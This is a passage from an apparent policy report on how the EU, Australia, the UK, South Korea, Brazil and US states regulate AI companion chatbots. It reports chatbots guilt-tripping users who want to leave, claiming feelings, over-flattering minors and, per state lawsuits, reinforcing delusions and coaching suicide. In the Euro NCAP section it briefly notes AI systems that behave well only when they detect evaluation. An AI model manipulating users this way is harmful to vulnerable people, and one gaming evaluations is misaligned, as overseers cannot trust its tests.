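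Other EU rules apply to companions only to a limited extent. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to very large platforms and search engines. ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU by October 2025, and in April 2026 the Commission was considering whether to designate it. Goutbeek warns that designation would cover searches, not the conversations in which people confide. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk cover harmful manipulation, but they apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and people grew attached to Replika long before such models existed.

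The evidence needed for enforcement is also hard to gather. If a psychiatrist studies how a chatbot affects patients, the chatbot may count as a medical device and require registration and approval, even though the same patients can use it at home without either.

Goutbeek's argument is more convincing. Two years passed between Replika's suspension and the fine, even though a missing age check is easy to prove. Proving that a companion's affection made someone ill would take much longer. By calling for periodic reminders, the Commission concedes that one notice is too little for a product that people may use every day for years. But more notices would not make it easier to end a conversation with a character that claims to be hurt.

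### The Digital Fairness Act and proposals on minors

The Digital Fairness Act is a planned EU law against deceptive design, addictive design and personalized practices that exploit people's weaknesses. It was still in preparation in April 2026, when Goutbeek expected it in the second half of the year and suggested three things it should include.

The first is to ban advertising in AI products that people use for emotional support. Advertising earns a company more the longer users stay and the more they reveal, whereas a subscriber who chats all night adds to its computing bill. A ban would remove one motive for manipulative design, but subscription apps would still have another, because they lose money when a user leaves for good. Nomi, which sells subscriptions, pleaded with a tester who wanted to cancel, and Rauh and colleagues found manipulative design in all five of the apps they examined.

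A ban could also take a free service away from people who cannot afford a paid one. Goutbeek replies that AI therapy should go through medical approval if it works, and that nobody loses much from a ban if it doesn't. That answer suits therapy better than companionship, because someone may value talking to a character in the evening even if it has no measurable medical benefit.

The second suggestion is a duty of care that would depend on how people use a product, not on how the company markets it, so it would cover a general assistant in which many users confide. The duty would prohibit replies that make users feel guilty for wanting to leave, and characters that claim to be in love with users. The case of the woman in Lyon would then depend only on what the chatbot wrote, instead of on the three elements of Article 5. Companies would also have to plan for the end of a service and let users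 take their data elsewhere, which Doubao's users would have welcomed.

Finally, Goutbeek proposes an independent body that would test companions and publish ratings, as Euro NCAP has done for cars since 1997. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but after the Rover 100 received one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Testers could check, in several languages, whether companions make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and whether safeguards weaken in long conversations. Companions would be harder to rate than cars because they change with every update and adapt to each user. The European Commission also describes AI systems that learn to recognize when they are being evaluated and behave well only during the evaluation.

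In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. The resolution is not binding, and the Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself. If the age limit became law, a 15-year-old would need a parent's consent to use any AI companion, even one that only helps with Spanish practice. China does not require consent in that case, but it bans virtual romantic partners for anyone under 18, while the Parliament's proposal would allow them from 16.

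## Australia, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Brazil

Australia, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Brazil have no separate companion law either. South Korea relies on a general AI law, much as the EU does, and the other three apply online safety laws written largely for social media. This is faster than passing a companion law, because a regulator with legal powers already exists and legislators don't have to agree on what a companion is. But online safety laws deal mostly with harmful content, and a teenager can become dependent on a companion that never produces harmful content.

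### Australia's codes on explicit content

In September 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, registered six codes that the industry had drafted. They cover companion chatbots as well as app stores, games, pornography sites and other services, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. The rules for companion chatbots took effect in March 2026.

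Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, summarized the country's online safety codes in a statement distributed by Medianet (2026). The operator of a companion that can produce sexually explicit material must either stop it from doing so or check users' ages. The operator must also provide suitable crisis and mental health information. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* extends the first duty to high-impact violence and adds that age checks must be "accurate, robust, fair and reliable". The company, not the government, runs the checks and must follow Australian privacy law in doing so.

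The codes let a company skip age checks if its chatbot refuses explicit requests from everyone, which leaves a large gap. A 12-year-old could still spend every evening with a boyfriend character that flatters her, says it missed her and begs her not to go to bed, as long as it never becomes explicit. Of the seven design behaviors, the codes cover sexual role-play and the response to a crisis, but they do little about flattery, claims to have feelings, pleas to stay, prompts to return or the use of memory.

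A company that breaches a direction to comply with a code faces civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million (about $33 million), a serious threat to a small companion app. But the penalty Inman Grant described is for ignoring the direction, so a company that corrects its product when the regulator tells it to may not have to pay.

### What Australia asked four companion companies

On 16 October 2025, before the codes applied, the regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices requiring the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they were meeting the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations. It cited a report that Character.AI had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia that June. Companies that failed to answer risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to eSafety. Because the expectations are not binding, eSafety could use the notices to make companies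 describe their safeguards but not to make them improve those safeguards.

The regulator, eSafety, reported in March 2026 that Nomi and Chub AI had told it they employed no dedicated safety staff or moderators. Users can't discover this by testing an app. It matters for a crisis protocol because nobody at such a company has the specific job of checking whether the software detects when a user is suicidal.

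Character.AI reported that it had introduced or planned age checks, limits on open-ended chat and a system to analyze the sentiment of conversations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies* (2026). The Australian notice may have contributed to these changes, but the American lawsuits were also putting pressure on the company.

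### Australia's new clause on emotional dependence

Australia's Parliament passed a much broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026. The government had released a draft on 8 September and allowed two weeks for comments. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, later proposed the clause most relevant to AI companions, which the lower house adopted on 28 October.

Chaney's amendment adds a type of chatbot behavior to the harms from which services must protect children. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes its wording from the Guardian. The material or conduct must both simulate emotional intimacy and encourage or foster a child's dependence on it "in place of human relationships". Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that children may still use chatbots.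 The reports on the final vote describe other amendments but no change to this one, so it probably became law in the same form.

The clause suits a character that presents itself as a friend better than China's ban on virtual partners and relatives does. The evening before the lower house voted, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told an audience that people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "huge wake up call".

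The word "encourages" determines how much evidence the clause requires. If a chatbot tells a 13-year-old that his classmates will never understand him as it does, a regulator could argue that the message encourages dependence in place of human relationships, even if he still sees his friends. A chatbot that is merely always available and kind is harder to judge, because it may foster dependence without recommending it. The regulator would probably need evidence from many children to show this. For children, the clause can cover claims to have feelings, romantic role-play and pleas for the user to stay, and perhaps flattery and the use of memory when they encourage dependence.

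The Act also requires companies to assess risks in writing every year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms, according to *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026). This could cover the daily rewards and notifications that companion apps use to bring users back.

The Greens, a minor party whose Senate votes the government needed, obtained higher penalties. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the maximum rose from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. That is a huge increase for the largest technology companies, but 5% is only A$1 million for a companion startup with revenue of A$20 million, so the startup's maximum has fallen unless the Act also sets a fixed amount.

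*Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that people harmed by a platform's design could also sue for compensation. Tina Popa, a law lecturer quoted in the article, was speaking of social media companies. It is less clear whether parents could use the same right if their child became dependent on an AI companion.

David Brat, the US ambassador, objected that vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. "Emotional intimacy" is vague, and a cautious company might make its chatbot cold toward every child, including one who wants comfort after a bad day at school. The requirement of dependence should limit this, if the regulator explains early what dependence means. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

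Neither ABC News nor Smalley gives a start date for the new duties. The law firm Mallesons, in its note on the September draft, *Digital duty of care* (2026), expected the new system to replace the existing codes. Until it does, Australian children are protected from explicit content but not from dependence.

### Which chatbots the UK's Online Safety Act covers

The UK's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, does not mention companionship. Whether it covers a chatbot depends on the service around it. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* summarizes the position of Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Act covers a chatbot that forms part of:

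- a service on which users share content with one another;
- a search service that returns results from several websites or databases;
- a service that provides pornography, which must use "highly effective" age checks.

The UK's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that only talks to users one-to-one, does not search several sites and cannot generate pornography. The law firm CMS says Replika may be exempt because its users talk to a companion but not to each other. The Act probably does cover apps where people publish characters for others to chat with. The same character, such as a jealous boyfriend, could therefore be regulated on one app and unregulated on another, even if a teenager gets the same messages on both.

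Services covered by the Act must protect all users from illegal content and children from harmful content, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains. This can restrict sexual role-play with children and some of the worst replies to a suicidal user, since encouraging suicide is a crime in England and Wales. But flattery and pleas to stay are not illegal content. The Act also does not require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, a gap that a motion published by the UK Parliament criticizes.

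### Ofcom's investigations

In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which runs the companion service Joi.com. The service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Ofcom wanted to know whether Novi had the age checks that the Online Safety Act requires of sites with pornographic material. If it found a failure, it would issue a provisional decision and let Novi respond.

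Ofcom also opened a case against X that month over the Grok chatbot. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* compares this case with the Novi case. X is a social network, so the Act treats AI images that people post there like any other user content. But Ofcom noted that it generally could not act on images and videos that a chatbot creates without searching the internet.

Neither case is about attachment. Ofcom could investigate Joi.com because of pornography, and a similar company could leave the Act's scope by removing the explicit material, as long as its users couldn't share content and its chatbot didn't search the web. British law would then have no specific rule on how its chatbot characters treat a child who tries to log off.

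### British attempts to close the gap

The House of Lords tried to go much further on 18 March 2026, when it approved Baroness Kidron's amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill, which would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones supported the amendments, calling the harm "engineered by design" and describing chatbots as confidantes as well as tools (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

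The government preferred a power to change the law later by regulation. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it lets ministers amend an Act without passing a new one. Regulations are quicker to make, which helps when products change every few months, but Parliament has less chance to examine them. In June, RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still described the criminal offense as a proposal and identified no immediate risk for developers.

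The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act does give ministers a power that could affect companion AI. They can require online services to keep out children below a chosen age or restrict particular features, for instance through time limits and curfews, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. A minister could use it to impose a night closure like the one the Chinese app Xingye introduced for minors, but the power itself places no obligations on chatbots.

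The government has also said chatbots should keep children away from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". Teenagers could keep using mainstream chat apps, with an age check only for the explicit features. Critics cited by CMS object that this misses general companion apps whose users create intimate characters themselves. They have a point, because a character a teenager invents can be just as sexual as one the company designed, even if the app has no feature built for that purpose.

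On 24 November, Ofcom published research on chatbot use and a discussion paper on AI companions. Eight in ten British children use chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and some in both groups use them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

Two weeks later, on 8 December, the government opened a seven-week consultation on extending the Online Safety Act to more chatbots. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) describes these as standalone chatbots, which would include apps like Replika. But DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the aim is to protect people from illegal content. If the extension is limited to that, the Act would cover Replika but still let it tell a user that it will be lonely without her.

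### South Korea's notice without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 31 requires companies to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI. The duty applies whatever the product's purpose, so it covers every companion built on a language model.

The Korean law firm Shin & Kim explains that the duty falls on the company that delivers the service to the end user, not on a user who passes on the output. The Act also applies to activities abroad that affect users in Korea, so an American company offering an AI companion in Seoul has to give the notice.

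Like Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the rule addresses a chatbot's claim to be human but not the other six behaviors. The safety duties in South Korea's Act apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations that also meet two further conditions, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The developer of a small companion app is very unlikely to train such a model.

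Fines can reach 30 million won, about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, has suspended fines for at least a year, so a company that ignores the notice duty is unlikely to be fined before late January 2027. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry will also generally defer investigations, except where there is serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations.

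Under this exception, the ministry could investigate a suicide linked to a companion chatbot during the grace period. But a company that had displayed its AI notice would have met the transparency duty whatever the chatbot had said to the person who died, and the exception adds no rule about such conversations.

*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents in which the ministry aims for an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry says it is waiting because companies need time and support to adapt to a new law. That reason is more convincing for the Act's complicated duties, such as deciding whether a system has a high impact on people's rights, than for adding a sentence that tells users they are talking to an AI.

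### Brazil's child-protection law

Brazil's Law 15.211, known as the ECA Digital, has been in force since 17 March 2026 and protects under-18s on digital services. A summary from the children's rights organization Alana (2026) lists AI chatbots among the products it covers, along with social networks, games and connected toys.

The law applies to services aimed at children and to those children are likely to use. Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (2025) lists three signs of likely use: the service is attractive to children and they will probably use it, they can easily access it, and it poses a significant risk to their privacy, safety or development. The list joins them with "and", which suggests a service must meet all three, but the text calls them "situations", which could mean one is enough.

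Replika could meet all three criteria of the Brazilian test even though its terms exclude minors. So could a general assistant that pupils use for homework and then confide in. The test depends on who is likely to use the product, so it avoids the American problem of deciding whether an assistant was built to be a companion.

The Brazilian government's implementing rules add duties specific to language models and conversational agents, starting with Article 11. Data Privacy Brasil's *Análise dos atos normativos de implementação do ECA Digital* (2026) lists four: making clear that the interaction is synthetic, preventing behavioral manipulation, assessing the risks of the algorithms and adopting safeguards for children's development. On paper, these duties cover more of a companion's behavior than any rule yet in force in Australia, the UK or South Korea. The duty to disclose that the interaction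 is synthetic covers a companion's claim to be human. The duty to prevent manipulation could cover characters that make a child feel guilty for leaving, as well as notifications, flattery or remembered secrets used to lure the child back.

How far it does so will depend on what counts as manipulation. A companion that tells a 14-year-old "I'll cry if you go" is a fairly clear case. One that asks about her exam the next morning is harder to classify, and a regulator would need to know why the company built the feature and how it affects children's use. The required risk assessments could supply some of that evidence if companies measure the effects honestly.

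Other parts of the law cover age checks and parental controls. According to Machado Meyer's *Factsheet ECA Digital*, a service that must check age cannot rely on the user's own word, and app stores and operating systems must supply an age signal. A 15-year-old therefore could not pass the check just by entering a false birth year, as she might under California's SB 243. Parents must also have tools to limit the time their children spend on a service. These tools can limit a child's time with a companion that pleads for more, but only if a parent knows the child is using one.

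## The spread of state laws across the United States in 2026, and the federal response

A company that offers a companion across the United States faces different rules in each state that has passed a law, whereas Brazil has a single national law. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with these laws on 1 September. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

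The total was probably still twelve states in early December. California and New York each adopted a second law in the autumn, but both states were already counted. Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills during the year, according to Gluck and Fryc. Their tracker lists Michigan's SB 760 as having passed one chamber.

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a common structure in which a law sets a few duties toward every user, usually an AI notice and a crisis protocol, and stricter rules for minors. But Tobey and colleagues point out that New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's law have no stricter rules for minors. New York's second law adds some from January, which will leave Rhode Island as the only exception.

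### Which chatbots the laws cover

Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest definitions. Their laws cover AI services that are open to the public and primarily simulate human conversation, whether or not they were designed as companions. The law firm Seyfarth reads Colorado's law as aimed at general-purpose chatbots for consumers, which should include ChatGPT.

The laws in Washington and Connecticut cover chatbots that give humanlike responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A general assistant with memory probably meets that test. Oregon, Georgia and Hawaii use New York's three-part test of memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue.

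Most of these laws exempt homework assistants that stick to homework. Washington's law, for example, exempts school tools only if they "do not provide open-ended conversational companionship". An operator relying on this exemption has to stop its assistant from chatting with a pupil about a quarrel with a friend.

Hawaii is the only state without exemptions for business tools. The missing exemption matters more for general assistants than for tools like a bank's help chatbot, which doesn't ask customers how they are feeling and so fails the three-part test anyway. In Georgia, OpenAI could argue that it designed and marketed ChatGPT primarily for research or productivity. In Hawaii, it would have to argue that ChatGPT is not designed to simulate a relationship at all, which is harder to maintain about a product that remembers personal details, such as a user's divorce, and asks about them.

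### Claims to be human

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a companion from "claiming to be human", including when the user asks. The rule protects adults as well as minors. Connecticut adopted almost the same rule, although Tobey and colleagues say Washington goes furthest on this point. Oregon and Georgia restrict such claims only when the user is a minor.

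If the retired Replika user in Fresno moved to Seattle, he would see an AI notice at the start of each conversation and every three hours. The operator would also have to try to prevent replies that conflict with the notice, so "As real as you are" would no longer be a safe answer to his question. The character could still tell him that it is an AI and that it missed him all day, because Washington's rule for adults covers claims to be human but not claims to have feelings.

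Oregon goes further for minors. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) names claims to be "sentient or human", simulated emotional dependence on the user and simulated romantic interest. However, the law lists these as examples of statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to another person, so an operator could argue that "I love you" misleads nobody when it appears below an AI label. The better reading is that the legislature meant the listed statements to count automatically, since otherwise the list would add very little.

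### Pleas to stay, praise and rewards

Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures against eight "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know the user is a minor or direct the chatbot to minors. One is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account. Others include prompting the user to return for companionship, building a romantic bond, encouraging the user to keep secrets from parents and presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship.

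The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) contains nearly the same list of techniques, but requires that the technique be "intended to extend interaction". If a model picked up the habit of pleading during training, a company can say that nobody intended it. Washington's test is instead whether the technique causes the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship. This avoids part of that argument, although some items on Washington's list, such as praise "designed to foster emotional attachment", still depend on intent.

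Washington, Connecticut and Georgia all restrict excessive praise, but this doesn't cover all flattery. If a 15-year-old writes that all his friends secretly hate him and the chatbot agrees, it hasn't praised him, but it has confirmed what he already believed, and he may stay home instead of seeing them. An earlier version of Connecticut's bill addressed this by naming chatbots that put validating a user's beliefs ahead of facts or safety. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) warned that the clause could invite First Amendment challenges, and the enacted text doesn't contain it. The rule against isolating minors from friends might still apply to the boy's chatbot, but only if the operator designed it to isolate minors.

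For minors, several states adopted a version of the rule on rewards that California deleted from SB 243. Oregon's law covers rewards given "on a variable schedule or otherwise" to keep the user engaged, so it could cover even Replika's predictable daily reward. Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* covers unpredictable rewards intended to increase engagement. Both laws refer to what the companion does, so an operator could claim that a slot machine elsewhere in the app is not part of the companion.

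The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) avoids that problem. It forbids the operator to give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement with the companion, so it doesn't matter which part of the app awards them. Linky's slot-machine games would be hard to defend in Hawaii if the company knew a player was 14.

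### One bad conversation in 10,000

A duty to take reasonable measures allows some failures. If a companion pleads with a teenager not to leave in one conversation out of 10,000, and teenagers in a state have 50,000 conversations with it a day, an average of five conversations a day will include a plea. If the failures occur at random, a teenager who has three conversations a day has about a one-in-ten chance of getting at least one plea within a year.

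In Washington, those five pleas do not by themselves prove a violation. A court would ask what the operator did to prevent them, including whether it tested how the chatbot responds to goodbyes, screened replies and acted on complaints. If the unmodified model pleaded in one conversation out of ten, reducing that rate to one in 10,000 would be evidence of good work. But the operator might still lose if a cheap filter would have removed the remaining pleas.

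The earlier Connecticut bill instead used a capability test. It would have barred companies from offering a companion to minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" any of the listed conduct, such as a romantic interaction. If the chatbot in the example had given a romantic reply in tests instead of a plea, the operator could foresee another. Offering the chatbot to a minor would then be illegal even if that minor only ever had harmless conversations. Cutting the rate of romantic replies to one in a million would reduce the harm a hundredfold, but offering the chatbot to minors would still be illegal. DLA Piper concluded that such a law might function as a ban on chatbots for minors, much as Governor Newsom had said of California's AB 1064.

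A Senate amendment replaced Connecticut's whole bill, and the law the governor signed does not contain the capability test, although Tobey and colleagues still attributed it to the state in September. The enacted text lets operators serve minors if they have measures "that meet or exceed industry standards, to prevent" the listed conduct.

It is unclear who sets those standards. An operator whose companion gave romantic replies once in 10,000 conversations would look good if most competitors' rate were one in 1,000, but careless if it were one in 100,000. Manipulative design is common in companion apps, so a standard based on what companies do now could be very low. Written standards from an independent body would be more useful, but the law doesn't require courts to look to them.

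Hawaii has the strictest wording now in force on pleas to stay. An operator that knows or is reasonably certain that a user is a minor must "not allow" the companion to generate outputs that discourage the user from leaving. The next item in the same list, on sexually explicit images, requires only "reasonable measures". Courts usually assume that legislators who choose different words mean different things, so each of the five daily pleas could violate Hawaii's law. The company would argue that it didn't allow the pleas its filters missed. Even if it lost, it could keep offering the chatbot to minors, which the capability test would have prevented.

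Oddly, Hawaii has a stricter rule for a sentence like "Stay a bit longer" than for an explicit image. Its wording on such pleas covers tactics beyond simulated sadness, such as a last-minute promise to share something interesting.

### When an operator has to treat a user as a minor

These protections depend on what the operator knows about a user's age. The 15-year-old from California who signed up as 21 and then wrote about ninth grade would be treated differently in each state.

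Washington's protections for minors apply only if the operator knows she is a minor or directs the chatbot to minors. An operator of any other chatbot could therefore treat her as an adult if it never looks for signs of age. Oregon's protections apply if the operator "has reason to believe" she is a minor, and Georgia's apply if it reasonably should have known. Her messages about the chemistry test would help her case in both states, but neither law specifies whether an operator must read or scan conversations to find such messages.

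Connecticut uses the same "reason to believe" test as Oregon but adds a defense. An operator has not violated the main rules for minors if it had reason to believe, before providing the companion, that the user was an adult. A company could point to the birth year a user entered at sign-up. If courts accept that, the defense will seriously weaken the rules, because the test is meant to protect teenagers who lie about their age.

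According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, operators must use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate the age of anyone who has or opens an account, rather than wait for clues to the person's age.

Georgia's requirement is much narrower, since an operator needs age assurance only before giving access to a feature that may generate sexually explicit content. If its companion has no such feature, the operator can accept the girl's false birth year and let her use the companion as a best friend every evening, until it should have known the year was false. Georgia does limit the privacy risk by forbidding operators to sell the data they collect for age checks or use it for anything else. Hawaii's legislature instead wrote in its act that regulation should avoid making companies collect identity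 documents.

### When a user stays in crisis

If a man tells his AI companion that he wants to die and keeps typing after it shows him the 988 crisis line number, showing the number again would probably meet the referral duty under New York's 2025 law and SB 243.

Oregon goes further by requiring operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the companion provides "additional intervention" for someone who remains suicidal after a referral. The law doesn't describe the intervention, which might be a set of questions about immediate danger, written by clinicians, or an offer to connect the person to a counselor. It doesn't have to involve an employee of the operator, unlike in China's draft rules, which required a human takeover that the government later dropped.

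Connecticut also refers to clinical best practices, but only for how the chatbot makes a further referral to mental health services. Georgia requires "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that Connecticut doesn't define "clinical best practices", so operators can't be sure what will satisfy a regulator. Oregon doesn't define the term either. This is a weakness, because clinicians developed their practices for conversations between people. Still, an operator that consulted no clinician would find it difficult to defend its protocol in Oregon, and easier under most of the other laws.

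### Who can enforce the laws

The table compares five of the new laws.

| State | In force from | AI notice for adults | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 14 July 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | The state |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | At the start and every three hours | The state and injured users |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Injured users |
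| Connecticut | 1 January 2027 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | The attorney general |
| Georgia | 1 July 2027 | At the start and every three hours | The attorney general |

Washington treats a violation of its companion chatbot law as a breach of its Consumer Protection Act, and Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that users can sue under that act. In Oregon, as in California, an injured user can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

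Georgia's penalties could be by far the largest, at up to $10,000 for each knowing violation, with each day counted separately for each affected user. An operator that knowingly left out the notice for 1,000 users over 30 days could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $450,000 under New York's 2025 law, regardless of the number of users. A court is unlikely to impose the full amount on a small company, but the attorney general would have great leverage in settlement talks.

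### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules on 11 August 2026, though the law didn't require them. According to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, it wanted to clarify operators' duties, including what they must put in their annual reports.

MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes a proposed rule that would keep the AI notice visible throughout a minor's on-screen conversation. A teenager who talks for ninety minutes would see that notice the whole time but would never reach a reminder due after three hours.

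Colorado's annual reports could matter more, because the law lets the attorney general require any figures needed to judge "the efficacy and reliability" of an operator's safeguards. The state could ask operators how many suicidal messages their software missed in a test, a figure that can't be worked out from the referral counts reported under California's SB 243.

The office planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September and hold a hearing on 26 October, so the rules were still a proposal about two months before the law was due to take effect. The package also contains rules on automated decisions that the office must adopt before 1 January 2027, the day the chatbot duties begin. Operators will have little time to adapt if the final text differs from the draft.

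### Congress and the White House

Congress has passed neither a companion chatbot law nor a general law overriding state AI rules. In late October 2026, ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

In October 2025, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. A rival Senate bill, the CHAT Act, would let minors use companions with a parent's consent. The GUARD Act is stricter, but it defines companions by their purpose. It could therefore bar a 16-year-old from Replika but let him confide in a general assistant, with no rules on how that assistant pleads with him or praises him. Washington's law would let him use both but restrict how they behave toward him.

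President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state laws, a step known as preemption. The order bars the bill from overriding lawful state rules on child safety, but it sets no such limit on the lawsuits.

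The child-safety exception would protect only part of a typical companion law. In Washington's law, it would cover the rules on manipulating minors, which are clearly about child safety, but not the AI notice for adults or the crisis protocol for suicidal adults. The order cannot repeal any of these laws, because only Congress or a court can displace a state statute.

Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) reports that the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026 aimed at preempting state AI laws, and that more than 50 Republicans objected. Earlier attempts had failed. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to a news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC (2026). That November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit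 Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

There is a good case for national rules. Depending on the state, a small app company has to work out whether it "knows", "has reason to believe" or "reasonably should have known" that the same girl is 15, and these differences don't make her safer. But preemption helps users only if the federal law's protections are at least as good as the ones it removes. A moratorium would have removed the states' protections without replacing them.

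### Eight states sue OpenAI

States can also act under consumer protection laws that are not specific to chatbots. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes. A coalition of state attorneys general had been investigating the company since at least June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

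The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of lying about safety while ChatGPT coached people to commit suicide, "all while pretending to be their fake friend".

The states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The safeguards could change ChatGPT more than the penalties would. The new state laws restrict excessive praise only for minors, but a court that found ChatGPT's flattery unfair to consumers could order OpenAI to reduce it for adults too.

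OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that no system can be perfect. It mentioned its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards.

A fair criticism of regulation by lawsuit is that a judgment against OpenAI would not bind Replika or Nomi, and a general ban on unfair practices doesn't specify which replies their engineers must prevent. But the attorneys general of Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska could sue over past conduct without waiting for their states' companion laws to take effect in 2027. They would not have to prove that ChatGPT is a companion, only that OpenAI misled consumers or treated them unfairly. A claim of deception is much harder to bring against a company that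 never promised its chatbot was safe.

States have succeeded with this approach before. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating New Mexico's consumer protection laws, a verdict that Hawaii's legislature cited in its companion law. Meta later agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). However, 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023, while only nine states have sued OpenAI so far.

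## California and New York restrict what chatbots may do with children

California and New York did not join the lawsuits against OpenAI, but each adopted a second chatbot law in 2026. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October. SB 1119's official short title is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum considers the two laws the most comprehensive on chatbots so far.

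Both laws target chatbots that flatter minors, simulate feelings or engage in romance with them. California requires operators to assess risks, take reasonable measures and keep records. New York lists twelve features that chatbots may not have when talking to minors.

### California: check ages or treat everyone as a child

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what the software can do. Eichen and Leong (2026), in their paper *Adam's Law*, therefore expect the law to cover some general-purpose assistants. Colleges that offer a chatbot only for education are exempt, as are employers that offer one only to their staff.

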